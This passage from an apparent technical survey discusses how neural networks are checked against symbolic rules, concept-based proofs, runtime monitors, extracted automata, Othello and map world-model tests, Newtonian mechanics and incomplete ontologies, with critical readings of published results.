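| Logic | Value of a → b | Result for a = 0.9, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean, cut at 0.5 | 0 if a ≥ 0.5 and b < 0.5, otherwise 1 | 0 |
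| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.3 |
| Gödel | max(1 − a, b) | 0.2 |
| Product | 1 − a + a · b | 0.28 |

All four logics mark this pixel as suspicious. Their results differ for a borderline pixel with scores of 0.51 and 0.49, where Boolean logic still gives 0 but Łukasiewicz logic gives 0.98. The choice of logic also affects how the five masks combine into "body part". If each probe gives a weak reading of 0.2, Łukasiewicz logic adds the readings to get 1, while Gödel logic takes the highest, which is 0.2.

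For error detection, Schwalbe and colleagues compared Boolean, Łukasiewicz and Product logic. They used the Gödel implication only in preliminary comparisons and summary scores. They rejected a second form of the Product implication, min(1, b/a), because it raised too many false alarms. For a background pixel with a = 0.02 and b = 0.005, where there is almost certainly no body part, that form gives 0.25, while the form in the table gives 0.98.

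Averaging the rule's value over all pixels gives a truth value for the picture, and averaging over pictures gives a score for the detector. Mask R-CNN scored between 0.991 and 0.994, and EfficientDet between 0.975 and 0.988, depending on the logic. These scores are inflated because the rule holds automatically wherever there is no body part, which is most of the area of most photographs. Probes that never found a body part would give every detector a perfect score.

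### How well violations reveal missed people

The pictures came from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which the joints and eyes of many people are marked. The researchers drew circles and lines around these points to make training masks for the probes. They then used COCO's validation pictures to test whether violations of the rule pointed to people the detector had missed.

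Each pixel's alarm value was 1 minus the rule's truth value, and each picture's was the highest average in any window of 33 by 33 pixels, about the size of a typical head. A picture counted as faulty if the detector had missed a person in at least half the pixels of some window. The table shows the results with calibrated probes. AUC is the chance that a faulty picture gets a higher alarm value than a sound one, so guessing would give 0.5.

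| Detector | Logic | AUC | F1 with the alarm set at 0.5 | F1 with the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | Boolean | 0.620 | 0.144 | 0.458 |
| Mask R-CNN | Łukasiewicz | 0.632 | 0.295 | 0.461 |
| Mask R-CNN | Product | 0.632 | 0.243 | 0.465 |
| EfficientDet | Boolean | 0.676 | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| EfficientDet | Łukasiewicz | 0.695 | 0.592 | 0.755 |
| EfficientDet | Product | 0.696 | 0.523 | 0.753 |

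Fuzzy logic helped a lot when the alarm threshold stayed at 0.5, but very little once the threshold was tuned. An engineer with labelled pictures for tuning could therefore use Boolean logic and lose very little.

Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule can uncover a substantial share of detection errors. The image-level scores support this less than they seem to, because they lack a baseline. In this setup 27.7% of the pictures were faulty, which fits the Mask R-CNN results. A monitor that flagged every picture would then have an F1 of 0.43, only slightly below the best score of 0.465. For EfficientDet, the published scores suggest that about 58% of the pictures were faulty, so the same monitor would have an F1 of about 0.74.

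One reported setting for EfficientDet finds at least 98% of the faulty pictures, with at least 60% of its alarms correct. If 580 of 1,000 pictures are faulty, that could mean up to 947 alarms. A stricter setting is more useful for an engineer who wants examples of the detector's mistakes. It finds only about a tenth of the faulty pictures, but at least 95% of its alarms are correct. The alarms were also better at showing where in a picture the error was, with a pixel-level AUC of 0.83 to 0.85.

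A second rule, "a person should have a body part", was meant to catch boxes drawn where there is no person. The monitor ranked Mask R-CNN's boxes well, with an AUC of 0.93. But only 1.6% of the boxes were false, and the best F1 was 0.25, so either most alarms were wrong or the monitor missed most of the false boxes. For EfficientDet, where 0.03% of the boxes were false, the best F1 was 0.12.

The test was small, with only two detectors and two rules. The University of Lübeck's *Runtime Verification of Computer Vision Deep Neural Networks against Symbolic Constraints*, an undated call for a student thesis, makes the same point and proposes a comparison across architectures, datasets and rules. One of its open questions is how many of a network's failures break a known rule, which matters because even a perfect rule monitor would miss the failures that don't.

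### Detector, probe, rule or scene

If a pixel scores 0.9 for "leg" and 0.2 for "person", the detector may have missed a person, or the probe may have responded to something else, such as a table leg. The picture may also show a doll, in which case both scores could be reasonable and the pixel is one of the exceptions that "usually" in the rule allows for.

The probes were unreliable. Even with the best threshold, the Mask R-CNN probes' masks overlapped the labelled masks by 0.44 of their combined area for eyes and 0.18 for wrists. EfficientDet's figures were lower for every body part. Some of the poor overlap comes from the labels, which used a circle around the joint as a rough outline of the wrist. The masks were also coarser than the pictures, so an arm's mask could extend past the edge of the person's box and break the rule there.

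Probes can also learn the background. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) examined probes of this general type for more than 50 concepts in seven network architectures. The probes often picked up background bias, and some did worse on road scenes. This is a particular problem for a pedestrian detector, because those are the scenes where the rule matters most.

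When Schwalbe and colleagues looked at the pictures with the worst scores, they found some recognizable faults in the detectors. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when an object divided a person into separate parts, and it seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. A developer could add training pictures of partly covered people in response. This inspection is probably the most convincing use of the method, because a person decides in each case what went wrong.

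On labelled test pictures, a team can tell the explanations apart by replacing the probe's mask with the labelled body parts. If the violation remains, the probe didn't cause it. A monitor in a car on the road can't run this check because the pictures it receives have no labels.

The absence of an alarm is also ambiguous, because the probe and the detector use the same network's activations. If a pedestrian in dark clothing barely affects those activations, the readings might be 0.05 for "leg" and 0.02 for "person", which gives the rule a value of 0.97 under Łukasiewicz logic. The monitor would then raise no alarm, even though missing a pedestrian is one of the most dangerous kinds of error.

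### Calibration

Treating a probe's output as a degree of truth makes sense only if higher outputs mean that the concept is more likely to be present. A probe is calibrated if, among the pixels it scores at 0.9, about 90% show the body part. If only 60% do, correcting the score from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the Łukasiewicz value in the earlier example from 0.3 to 0.6. This lowers the alarm value from 0.7 to 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so there is no longer an alarm.

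Calibration made little difference. Schwalbe and colleagues used a Laplace approximation, which estimates how uncertain the probe's weights are and makes its outputs less confident where that uncertainty is large. With Product logic, this raised the image-level AUC from 0.689 to 0.696 for EfficientDet and left it at 0.632 for Mask R-CNN. One reason is that the probes in the main experiments were already fairly well calibrated. The correction reduced their maximum calibration error only from 0.146 to 0.140, compared with a reduction from 0.62 to 0.45 for probes trained with another common loss, the Dice loss.

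Calibration can reduce the number of violations caused by an overconfident probe, but an engineer can't use it to identify them. It also holds only on average over the pictures used to calibrate the probe. At a score of 0.9, a leg probe could be right 90% of the time across COCO but much less often in pictures of roads.

### Spatial rules learned from concept masks

The rule about body parts came from people. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2020), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, worked in the other direction and learned rules from the network. They trained networks to tell normal faces from faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. Probes located these features, and a program converted the positions into facts such as "part A is above part B". From 100 pictures and the network's answers to them, inductive logic programming, a method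 that searches for logical rules to fit examples, produced this rule for a VGG16 network:

a picture shows a face if it contains a nose above a mouth, and some other part above the nose

The rule gave the same answer as the network on 99.6% of 1,998 test pictures. As with the train networks of Ferreira and colleagues, this agreement is weak evidence about how the network works, because the network was itself more than 99% accurate.

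If the features can only trade places with each other, the rule is exact, because when the nose is above the mouth and something is above the nose, the eyes must be in the top two places. A better test would use a face with one eye in its normal place and the other on the chin. The rule still classifies this as a face, so if the network doesn't, the rule has left out part of what the network learned.

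The program also used the closed-world reading, so it counted a nose as absent if the probe failed to find it. A probe error can therefore change both the rule the program learns and the answer the rule gives.

### Weighted rules about embeddings

Some rules refer to the network's vectors directly, for instance "items with similar vectors usually belong to the same class". Shakya, Thapa Magar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Verification of Embeddings with Hybrid Markov Logic*, test rules of this kind. In Markov logic each rule has a weight, and breaking it makes a situation less probable instead of impossible:

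P(situation) = exp(w₁ s₁ + w₂ s₂ + …) / Z

Here sᵢ is the number of cases in which rule i holds, wᵢ is its weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a rule has weight 1, each additional violation makes the situation about 2.7 times less probable. The hybrid version also accepts numerical terms, such as the distance between two vectors.

Shakya and colleagues applied this to graph networks, which classify items using the links between them. They learned the weights from one network's vectors and tested whether another network's vectors gave the rule a similar probability. They then added noise to the data that left classification accuracy about the same. Several checks that had passed on the original data now failed, and some that had failed now passed. Counting t-values beyond about 2 as failures, 6 of 36 comparisons failed on the original data and 10 of 36 on the noisy data.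 So the method can detect changes that don't show up in accuracy, though the difference is modest.

People supplied the rule in these tests, but another trained network determined how strongly it should hold. A failed check therefore shows that this network and the one being tested differ, but not which of them is wrong.

### Networks built for proofs

All of these checks cover only the inputs tested. To prove that a rule holds for every input, engineers can build a network whose final step is explicit logic. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, present a design of this type, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR). It has three parts:

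1. A neural network, the concept encoder, turns the picture into concepts such as "red" and "square".
2. A second neural network, the selector, picks one rule from a rulebook that the system has learned in training.
3. A program applies the chosen rule to the concepts and returns the answer.

Suppose the rulebook for "apple" contains two rules, "red" and "red and not square". With s₁ and s₂ standing for the selector's choice, exactly one of which is true, the whole final step is:

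apple ⇔ (s₁ ∧ red) ∨ (s₂ ∧ red ∧ ¬square)

There are two choices of rule and four combinations of the concepts, so a program can check all eight cases. In every case where "apple" is true, "red" is also true, which proves that the system can't answer "apple" without the concept "red". For larger rulebooks, engineers can use standard verification software.

Debot and colleagues verified that a CMR trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, never predicts "wavy hair" when the concept "bald" is true. The logic reduced accuracy only slightly. In the main test, CMR got all three target labels right for 63.2% of the pictures, compared with 65.3% for an ordinary network.

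The proof holds for every picture, because any picture must lead to one of the cases the program has checked. But it only relates the concept encoder's output to the final answer. If the encoder fails to detect that a man is bald, CMR can label him "wavy hair" without breaking the rule. The proof can't extend to real baldness because, as with trucks, nobody has an exact mathematical description of all pictures of bald people.

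The selector is also outside the proof, and it takes the whole image as input. Debot and colleagues show that with three suitable rules it can produce any answer whatever the concepts are, so the rules don't explain the answer. This can happen even when a property has been verified. Suppose the rulebook for "wavy hair" holds only "not bald" and "not bald, with every other concept present". The second rule practically never holds, so for anyone who isn't bald, the selector decides the answer by choosing between the rules. The rule about baldness is still provable, but the reasons for the answer lie in the selector.

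*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) presents H-CMR, the successor to CMR, which also learns rules that define some concepts through others, without circular definitions. Engineers can then check statements such as "if the wings are black, they aren't white and the bird isn't a pigeon". This is much closer to an ontology because it includes exclusions between concepts. As in CMR, a neural network still predicts the first concepts, from which the others are derived, directly from the picture.

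Experts can also write their own rules into H-CMR. In one experiment with handwritten digits, Debot and colleagues supplied rules that defined 18 concepts in terms of 10 others, which kept accuracy high when labels were scarce. An engineer could enter part of an ontology in the same way. The system would then always obey those rules, so its agreement with them would not be independent evidence, as with realignment.

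Results from *COCOLogic-V2* (2026) suggest that perception is a serious obstacle for systems that reason from concepts. The benchmark tests whether such systems learn logical rules about the objects in photographs. All the concept-based models scored above 80% overall, but mostly by distinguishing pictures that satisfy a rule from easy counterexamples. On harder counterexamples, accuracy fell as the concept readings became noisier, and was lowest with concepts from CLIP.

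Some researchers have tried to include perception in the proof by using a second network to define the concept. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a language for specifying how the outputs of the network being checked should relate to those of a "specification network". A proof could then start from the pixels, but any mistake in the specification network would become part of the specification. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses CLIP to give meaning to concepts in a ResNet classifier. It reports that proofs are possible for networks of this size, but that the properties hold only in small regions of the input space. Violations sometimes revealed real problems in the model or the specification, but often came from noise in how the researchers had defined the region.

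### Monitoring a network in use

Because proofs don't cover perception, much of the work in 2025 and 2026 uses rules to monitor a system while it runs. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses concept statements like those in the ResNet study, but measures how often they hold instead of proving them. It uses the results to locate faults and raise alarms.

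Training a monitor is difficult because real violations are rare. A photograph that shows a person's leg nearly always shows a person, so the training data contain almost no violations of the rule "if there is a leg, there is a person". Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, create violations by combining features from different pictures. For this rule, their method could take the features for "leg" from a picture with a leg and those for "person" from a picture without people. Both labels are known, so ordinary logic shows that the rule is false for the combination.

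On two video datasets and one photo dataset, this method detected violations better than treating the concepts as independent or training on features from the same picture. A single network trained on the same combinations did almost as well as one that followed the structure of the rule, so most of the improvement came from the added examples.

Unlike the alarms of Schwalbe and colleagues, those of Ascárate and colleagues may be caused by an unusual scene instead of a faulty network. One rule used by Ascárate and colleagues requires a baby in a video to have an adult watching from behind. If the baby is alone, the alarm should sound even though the network has perceived everything correctly. A car or robot may need to respond differently to an unusual scene than to a faulty network.

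Other monitors check rules about the order of events. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the example of a robot that must not drop an object before reaching the deposit box. The basic statements in its rules, such as "the gripper is holding an object", refer directly to the network's embeddings, so engineers don't have to build a new perception module for every concept. But it warns that two situations can have similar embeddings and still differ in the way that matters for the rule. A gripper that has just let go of a cup may look almost the same as one holding it.

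*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) offers a statistical guarantee for rules of this type. At each moment the monitor estimates how comfortably the system satisfies the rule, for instance by how many metres a robot clears an obstacle. The estimate must not exceed the true value, with a probability of at least 1 − α:

P(estimated margin ≤ true margin) ≥ 1 − α

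With α = 0.05, the estimate is too optimistic at most 5% of the time. Unlike the proofs for CMR, this guarantee covers errors of perception, because it is based on comparing the monitor's estimate with the real state of the system. But it allows some errors, and it depends on recorded runs in which the real state is known. If the robot moves to a building with different lighting, those runs may no longer represent what its camera sees. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues, about monitors in general, that calibrating a threshold on data doesn't make it a formal guarantee.

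## Comparing a network with qualitative and state-based models of a system

A rule such as "don't drop the object before reaching the deposit box" limits one aspect of how a system behaves over time. A qualitative model lists every state the system can be in and every change it can make between states, so it could serve as a reference for checking a network that predicts how something changes, such as the water level in a tank.

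### From quantities to a graph of states

Engineers begin a qualitative model by choosing its quantities and giving each a few landmark values, where the system's behaviour can change. In the earlier example of the tank with a tap and a drain, the water level's landmarks are the bottom and the rim, which separate its three values.

The next step is to state how the quantities influence each other. The two flows determine the direction of the level, as before, but the level also affects the outflow, because deeper water pushes harder through the drain:

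outflow = M⁺(level), with M⁺(0) = 0

M⁺ stands for any function that increases with the level. The engineer doesn't need to know which one.

Suppose the drain is open and the tap runs at a constant rate. The level's three values and three directions of change make nine combinations. An empty tank has no outflow, so its level can only rise, which rules out two combinations and leaves seven states.

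| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Empty, rising | Partly full, rising |
| Partly full, rising | Partly full, steady; or full, steady; or full, rising |
| Partly full, steady | None |
| Partly full, falling | Partly full, steady |
| Full, steady | None |
| Full, falling | Partly full, falling |
| Full, rising | None (the tank overflows, which the model doesn't cover) |

There are 42 possible changes from one of the seven states to another, and the model permits six of them. For example, a rising level can't start to fall, because it would first have to reach the height at which the two flows balance, and there it stops changing.

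The state "partly full, rising" has three possible successors because the model doesn't include the size of the drain. Agreement with the model is therefore fairly weak evidence. A network that predicted an overflow every time someone filled an empty tank would be consistent with these transitions, even if the real tank never overflowed.

### What a test would have to read from the network

The easiest test uses only the network's outputs. If the network predicts the level every ten seconds, a program can turn each prediction into a state and check each change of state against the table. The level approaches its balance point more and more slowly, so the engineer has to decide how small a change counts as "steady". The program must also allow for states that occur between two predictions, since a small tank could fill up in less than ten seconds.

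A sequence of predicted levels doesn't show whether the network has learned the influences. For that, the engineer can change one input and keep the rest the same:

if inflow a < inflow b, then predicted level for a ≤ predicted level for b

This tests for monotonic influence. A single pair of inputs that violates the inequality shows that the network has learned the influence incorrectly for at least some inputs.

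Testing the internal representations would take more work. The engineer would need probes for the level's value and direction of change and for the balance of the flows, with controls to show that the probes haven't just memorized their labels. The engineer would then have to strengthen "inflow" in the activations and check that the level's direction of change shifts towards "rising".

Keser and colleagues wrote their paper for researchers in qualitative reasoning, but they tested networks only against class hierarchies. They mention qualitative reasoning about space only as a future application, and none of their experiments involves a system that changes over time. Others may have tested networks against models from the qualitative-reasoning literature, but the closest cases with detailed results use a known state machine or a physical law as the reference instead.

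### Extracting a state machine by asking questions

A deterministic finite automaton is a state machine with a finite number of states and exactly one next state for each combination of state and input. (The graph for the tank isn't one, because one state has three successors.) For example, an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can recognize words that contain an even number of a's. Each "a" switches the state, and each "b" leaves it unchanged.

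In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extract automata from trained networks. The networks in this study read a sequence one symbol at a time, update a state vector after each symbol, and then accept or reject the whole sequence. The extraction uses L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which learns an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given sequence belongs to the language being learned. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a sequence that the automaton gets wrong.

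The network can answer a membership query by classifying the word. It has no direct way to answer an equivalence query, which concerns infinitely many words, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer:

1. They divide the network's state vectors into regions, starting with one region that contains them all. Each region counts as a state of a second, rougher automaton.
2. A program explores both automata in parallel until they disagree.
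3. The program runs the relevant words through the network. If the proposed automaton is wrong about one of them, that word goes back to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, so the program splits one and starts again.

Every state in the final automaton is there because of the network's output for some actual word. Extra states are therefore evidence about the network, whereas extra levels in a clustering tree may come from the clustering. But the final automaton and the network may still disagree on some words. For some networks the process takes a long time and produces more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues set limits on time or size.

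Some networks that had 100% accuracy on both training and test data for simple languages had not learned the intended language, and the method produced words that they misclassified. For instance, a network trained to recognize words with an even number of a's might classify every test word correctly and still misclassify a word of nine a's in a row.

This kind of mismatch is unusually easy to investigate because a program can decide exactly whether two automata accept the same words and, if they don't, find the shortest word on which they differ. Running that word through the network shows whether the network or the extraction is wrong.

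The same approach could in principle extract an ontology. *On the Complexity of Learning Description Logic Ontologies* (Ozaki, 2021) describes learning an ontology through membership and equivalence queries. The teacher who answers them is usually a human expert, but Ozaki notes that a neural network can also fill this role. Various results show that a learner can identify its target efficiently with both kinds of query, but that learning can become hard without one of them. This limits the approach for neural networks, because they can't reliably answer equivalence queries.

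### Merging and distinguishing states

Language models assign a probability to each possible next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting a sequence. A common way to test them against a state machine is to check whether their most likely next symbol is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can score well on this test without tracking the system's state. In the paper's example, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A model that picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of states.

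They propose two better tests. In both, the model accepts a continuation if it gives every symbol in it a probability above 1%. The merging test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. The model fails if it accepts any of 30 sampled continuations after one sequence but not the other.

The distinguishing test takes sequences that lead to two different states, q₁ and q₂. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and let B′ be the set that the model treats in this way. Then:

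recall = share of B that the model accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second

precision = share of B′ that is really legal from q₁ and not from q₂

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned taxi journeys into sequences such as "east, north, north" and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and one from random walks. In the last column of the table, each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by another random legal turn to simulate a detour.

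| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection read by a probe | Merging | Distinguishing: precision | Distinguishing: recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with changes | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

The first model gave a valid route 99% of the time when there were no detours. It had evidently learned to find routes without learning a consistent map. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. The random-walk model's map contained impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that runs east. When they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so scattered mistakes can't explain the model's bad map.

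The merging score is very strict, though. Suppose each continuation has 50 turns, so a pair of sequences involves 1,500 checks. If the model's probabilities fell on opposite sides of the 1% threshold in one check out of 2,000, the pair would still fail about half the time. So a score of 0.50 doesn't mean the model has half the map wrong. The random-walk model handled detours well until they affected 75% of turns, and even then 74% of its routes were valid.

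Large language models of the time did poorly on a similar test with logic puzzles. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues were complete, but its merging score was 0.21. The highest merging score among the eight models was 0.53.

Even perfect scores on these tests would not show whether a network has learned what causes what. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) points out that a model can learn which actions are possible without learning what they cause. It considers recordings of experts, whose hidden intentions can affect both their actions and what happens next. A model may then attribute an outcome to the action when it depends on the intention.

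### Othello boards in a network's activations

Studies of the board game Othello seem to suggest the opposite. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "C5, D6". The training data included neither the board nor the rules. One network learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and the other from championship games.

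The researchers trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. For the synthetic network, the best probe misread about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. They then changed the activations so that the probe read one square differently, and compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They report that these changes could control the output, so the network seems to use the information the probe reads.

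The probes needed a hidden layer to recover the board, since linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports linear representations in the same synthetic network. The result depends on whether the description of the board switches the colours according to whose turn it is or keeps black and white fixed. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extend the work to seven language models and report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples.

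Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on Li and colleagues' two networks, so the results can be compared. The last column shows the share of games that stayed legal when each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by another legal one.

| Training games | Illegal predictions | Squares misread by best probe | Merging | Distinguishing: precision | Distinguishing: recall | Legal games with replaced moves |
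|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01% | 1.7% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Championship | 5.17% | 9.4% | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

The synthetic network does well on every measure, but the measures conflict for the championship network. A probe can read more than 90% of its squares correctly, yet the network failed the merging test completely.

Part of this failure may come from the test. Championship players avoid bad moves, so a network that predicts their play well should give many legal moves a probability below 1%, and the test counts those moves as rejected. Two openings that lead to the same board may also reveal different things about the players, so a good predictor should treat them differently. But neither point explains the last column, where the moves the network rated most likely became illegal once a game left familiar lines.

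The championship network also trained on far fewer games, roughly 112,000 compared with 20 million for the network trained on random games. The table therefore can't show whether the difference in how well they learned the board comes from the type of game or the number of games.

### Knowledge that the output probabilities don't show

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) separates these explanations better. Emami, Qiang and Graf fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to write plans for two standard problems. In Blocksworld the task is to build a given stack of blocks, and in Logistics it is to deliver packages by plane. A file in a formal planning language specifies which actions are possible in each state. For example, the planner can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. The reference is therefore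 a set of explicit logical conditions, as in an ontology, but these conditions are about actions.

Emami and colleagues used equal numbers of plans from three sources: random walks, random walks that never return to an earlier state, and a planning program that looks for short solutions. All the models produced valid plans at least 97% of the time on new problems of the same size. The researchers then stopped each plan at a random step and checked whether the model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one.

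| Training plans | Blocksworld: all valid actions ranked first | Logistics: all valid actions ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% |
| Random walks without returns | 36% | 33% |
| Short solutions | 9% | 4% |

Linear probes, by contrast, separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly in the later layers of all the models, including those that ranked the actions badly. So a network can fail a test based on its probabilities but pass one based on its activations. This may be because undoing the last move is valid but never happens in the second set of walks, so a model that predicts those walks well should give it a low probability. The two sets were the same size, so the advantage of random walks here can't come from more data.

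Probes of the activations could detect whether the robot arm was empty, but were poor at identifying which block was on which. Emami and colleagues also didn't test whether the models use the information the probes found.

Good rankings did not lead to better plans on larger problems either. With six blocks instead of three to five, the model trained on plain random walks never reached the goal, while the one trained on short solutions reached it 59% of the time. The random walks had at most five steps, so larger problems probably differed more from that model's training data. Engineers still have to test a planner on larger problems to find out how well it handles them.

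### Learning a new task from a few examples

A network can also have a representation without using it to learn new tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by fine-tuning a model on many small artificial tasks. For Othello, each task gives every board a random label, 0 or 1. A model that relies on the board when it learns should give the same label to any two games that reach the same board, and often give different labels to games that reach different boards. The paper scores the model on each of these behaviours, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

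A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same architecture without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game hadn't given the network a tendency to learn new tasks in terms of the board.

The networks instead tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors but still gave the right legal moves. This makes sense for a network trained on next moves. It is also compatible with the probe results, because probing tests whether the board can be recovered from the activations in any way, while fine-tuning on a few examples depends on which features the network can most easily reuse.

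### Orbits and the law of gravity

The same 2025 study used Newtonian mechanics as a reference. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). In Newton's theory, the force between a planet and its sun is:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

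Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The team fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces, then looked for the law behind its predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when it used a model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

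This comparison may put the transformer at a hidden disadvantage. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, since gravity accelerates light and heavy planets equally, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. A network that receives only positions could therefore predict the wrong size for the force because its input lacks information about the planet's mass. That missing information wouldn't explain why the predicted forces also pointed in the wrong directions in the team's test on our solar system, or why the network did poorly on a broader set of 100 tasks based on the planets' states.

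Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. In the published network, the best linear readout of a coordinate had an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

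With that change, what the network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. Probes tested for the force and for the shape of the ellipse, which Kepler had used to describe orbits before Newton explained them.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

These results show that a transformer can represent the force accurately, but they don't overturn the earlier finding. Liu and colleagues used linear probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning test. All the planets in their data also orbit the same central mass, so the force depends only on position, and the probes can't show whether the network has learned how force varies with mass.

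The network given 100 past positions also predicted orbits more accurately than the one given two. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law both describe these orbits correctly, so a team that had chosen only Newton's law as its reference would have reported that the more accurate network did not match it.

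## When the ontology is incomplete, disputed or contradicted by the data

An ontology may leave something out, state something false, conflict with another ontology, or group things by a principle that doesn't show in the data. Any of these can produce a mismatch between the ontology and a sound network, and each calls for a different repair.

### Gaps, errors, disagreements and different principles

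Gaps in ontologies are easy to document. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) reports that the curators' ontology for Rhea, a public database of biochemical reactions, omits four properties that the database uses between 15,032 and 90,295 times each. It also cites a 2010 crawl of public data by Hogan and colleagues, in which 14.3% of statements used properties that none of the vocabularies in the crawl defined. The Gene Ontology had 12 terms for heart development until an expansion in 2011 raised the number to 280, according to *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues, 2025). If a network had a separate feature for each stage of heart development, few of those features would have matched a term before the expansion.

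Outright errors are often technical. The ontology of UniProt, the protein database that includes Swiss-Prot, requires one property to have floating-point values, but all 139 values in the data are integers. The ontology also allows at most one value per item for five other properties, and Orzechowski and colleagues found 82 entries and 3,859 citations with two. The ontology is probably wrong to require floating-point numbers, but the extra values could equally be errors in the data.

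The Gene Ontology has also had conceptual errors. Its molecular function branch is meant to list activities, but one of its terms was "structural molecule", which is a thing. Pitarch and colleagues also describe work by Ochs and colleagues, who found terms with missing or incorrect parents. Ochs and colleagues searched unusual parts of the hierarchy, where errors are more likely, so their results don't give an error rate for the whole ontology.

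Revising an ontology can change the result of a comparison even when the network stays the same. Biologists often test which Gene Ontology terms are unusually common in a list of genes, as Kendiukhov did with the genes that activated each feature. When the developers of the GOtrack server repeated this test on 2,500 lists of human genes with successive versions of the ontology and its annotations, the results were stable for only half of them. A team that reports how many features match the Gene Ontology should therefore name the version it used.

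Two ontologies of the same domain can also disagree. Orzechowski and colleagues had a language model write three ontologies for UniProt and compared them with the curated one. They looked at domain statements, which limit what kind of thing can have a property, and range statements, which limit what kind of value the property can take. Their measure was the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of statements, A and B:

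J = |A and B| / |A or B|

The result was 0.21 to 0.22, so only about a fifth of all the distinct statements appeared in both ontologies. The rest don't necessarily contradict each other. One ontology may classify a birthplace as a place and another as a city, and both can be true. But checks based on the two ontologies would flag different answers. The choice of reference mattered in the same way for the class trees from image-text models.

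An ontology can be correct and still group things by a principle that isn't reflected in the data. For example, WordNet groups birds with cats, and Wan and colleagues' trees classified photographs less accurately when they followed WordNet. Schwalbe and colleagues point out more generally that a network's vectors can separate classes accurately and still violate human expectations, for instance by grouping men and women mainly by hair instead of as people.

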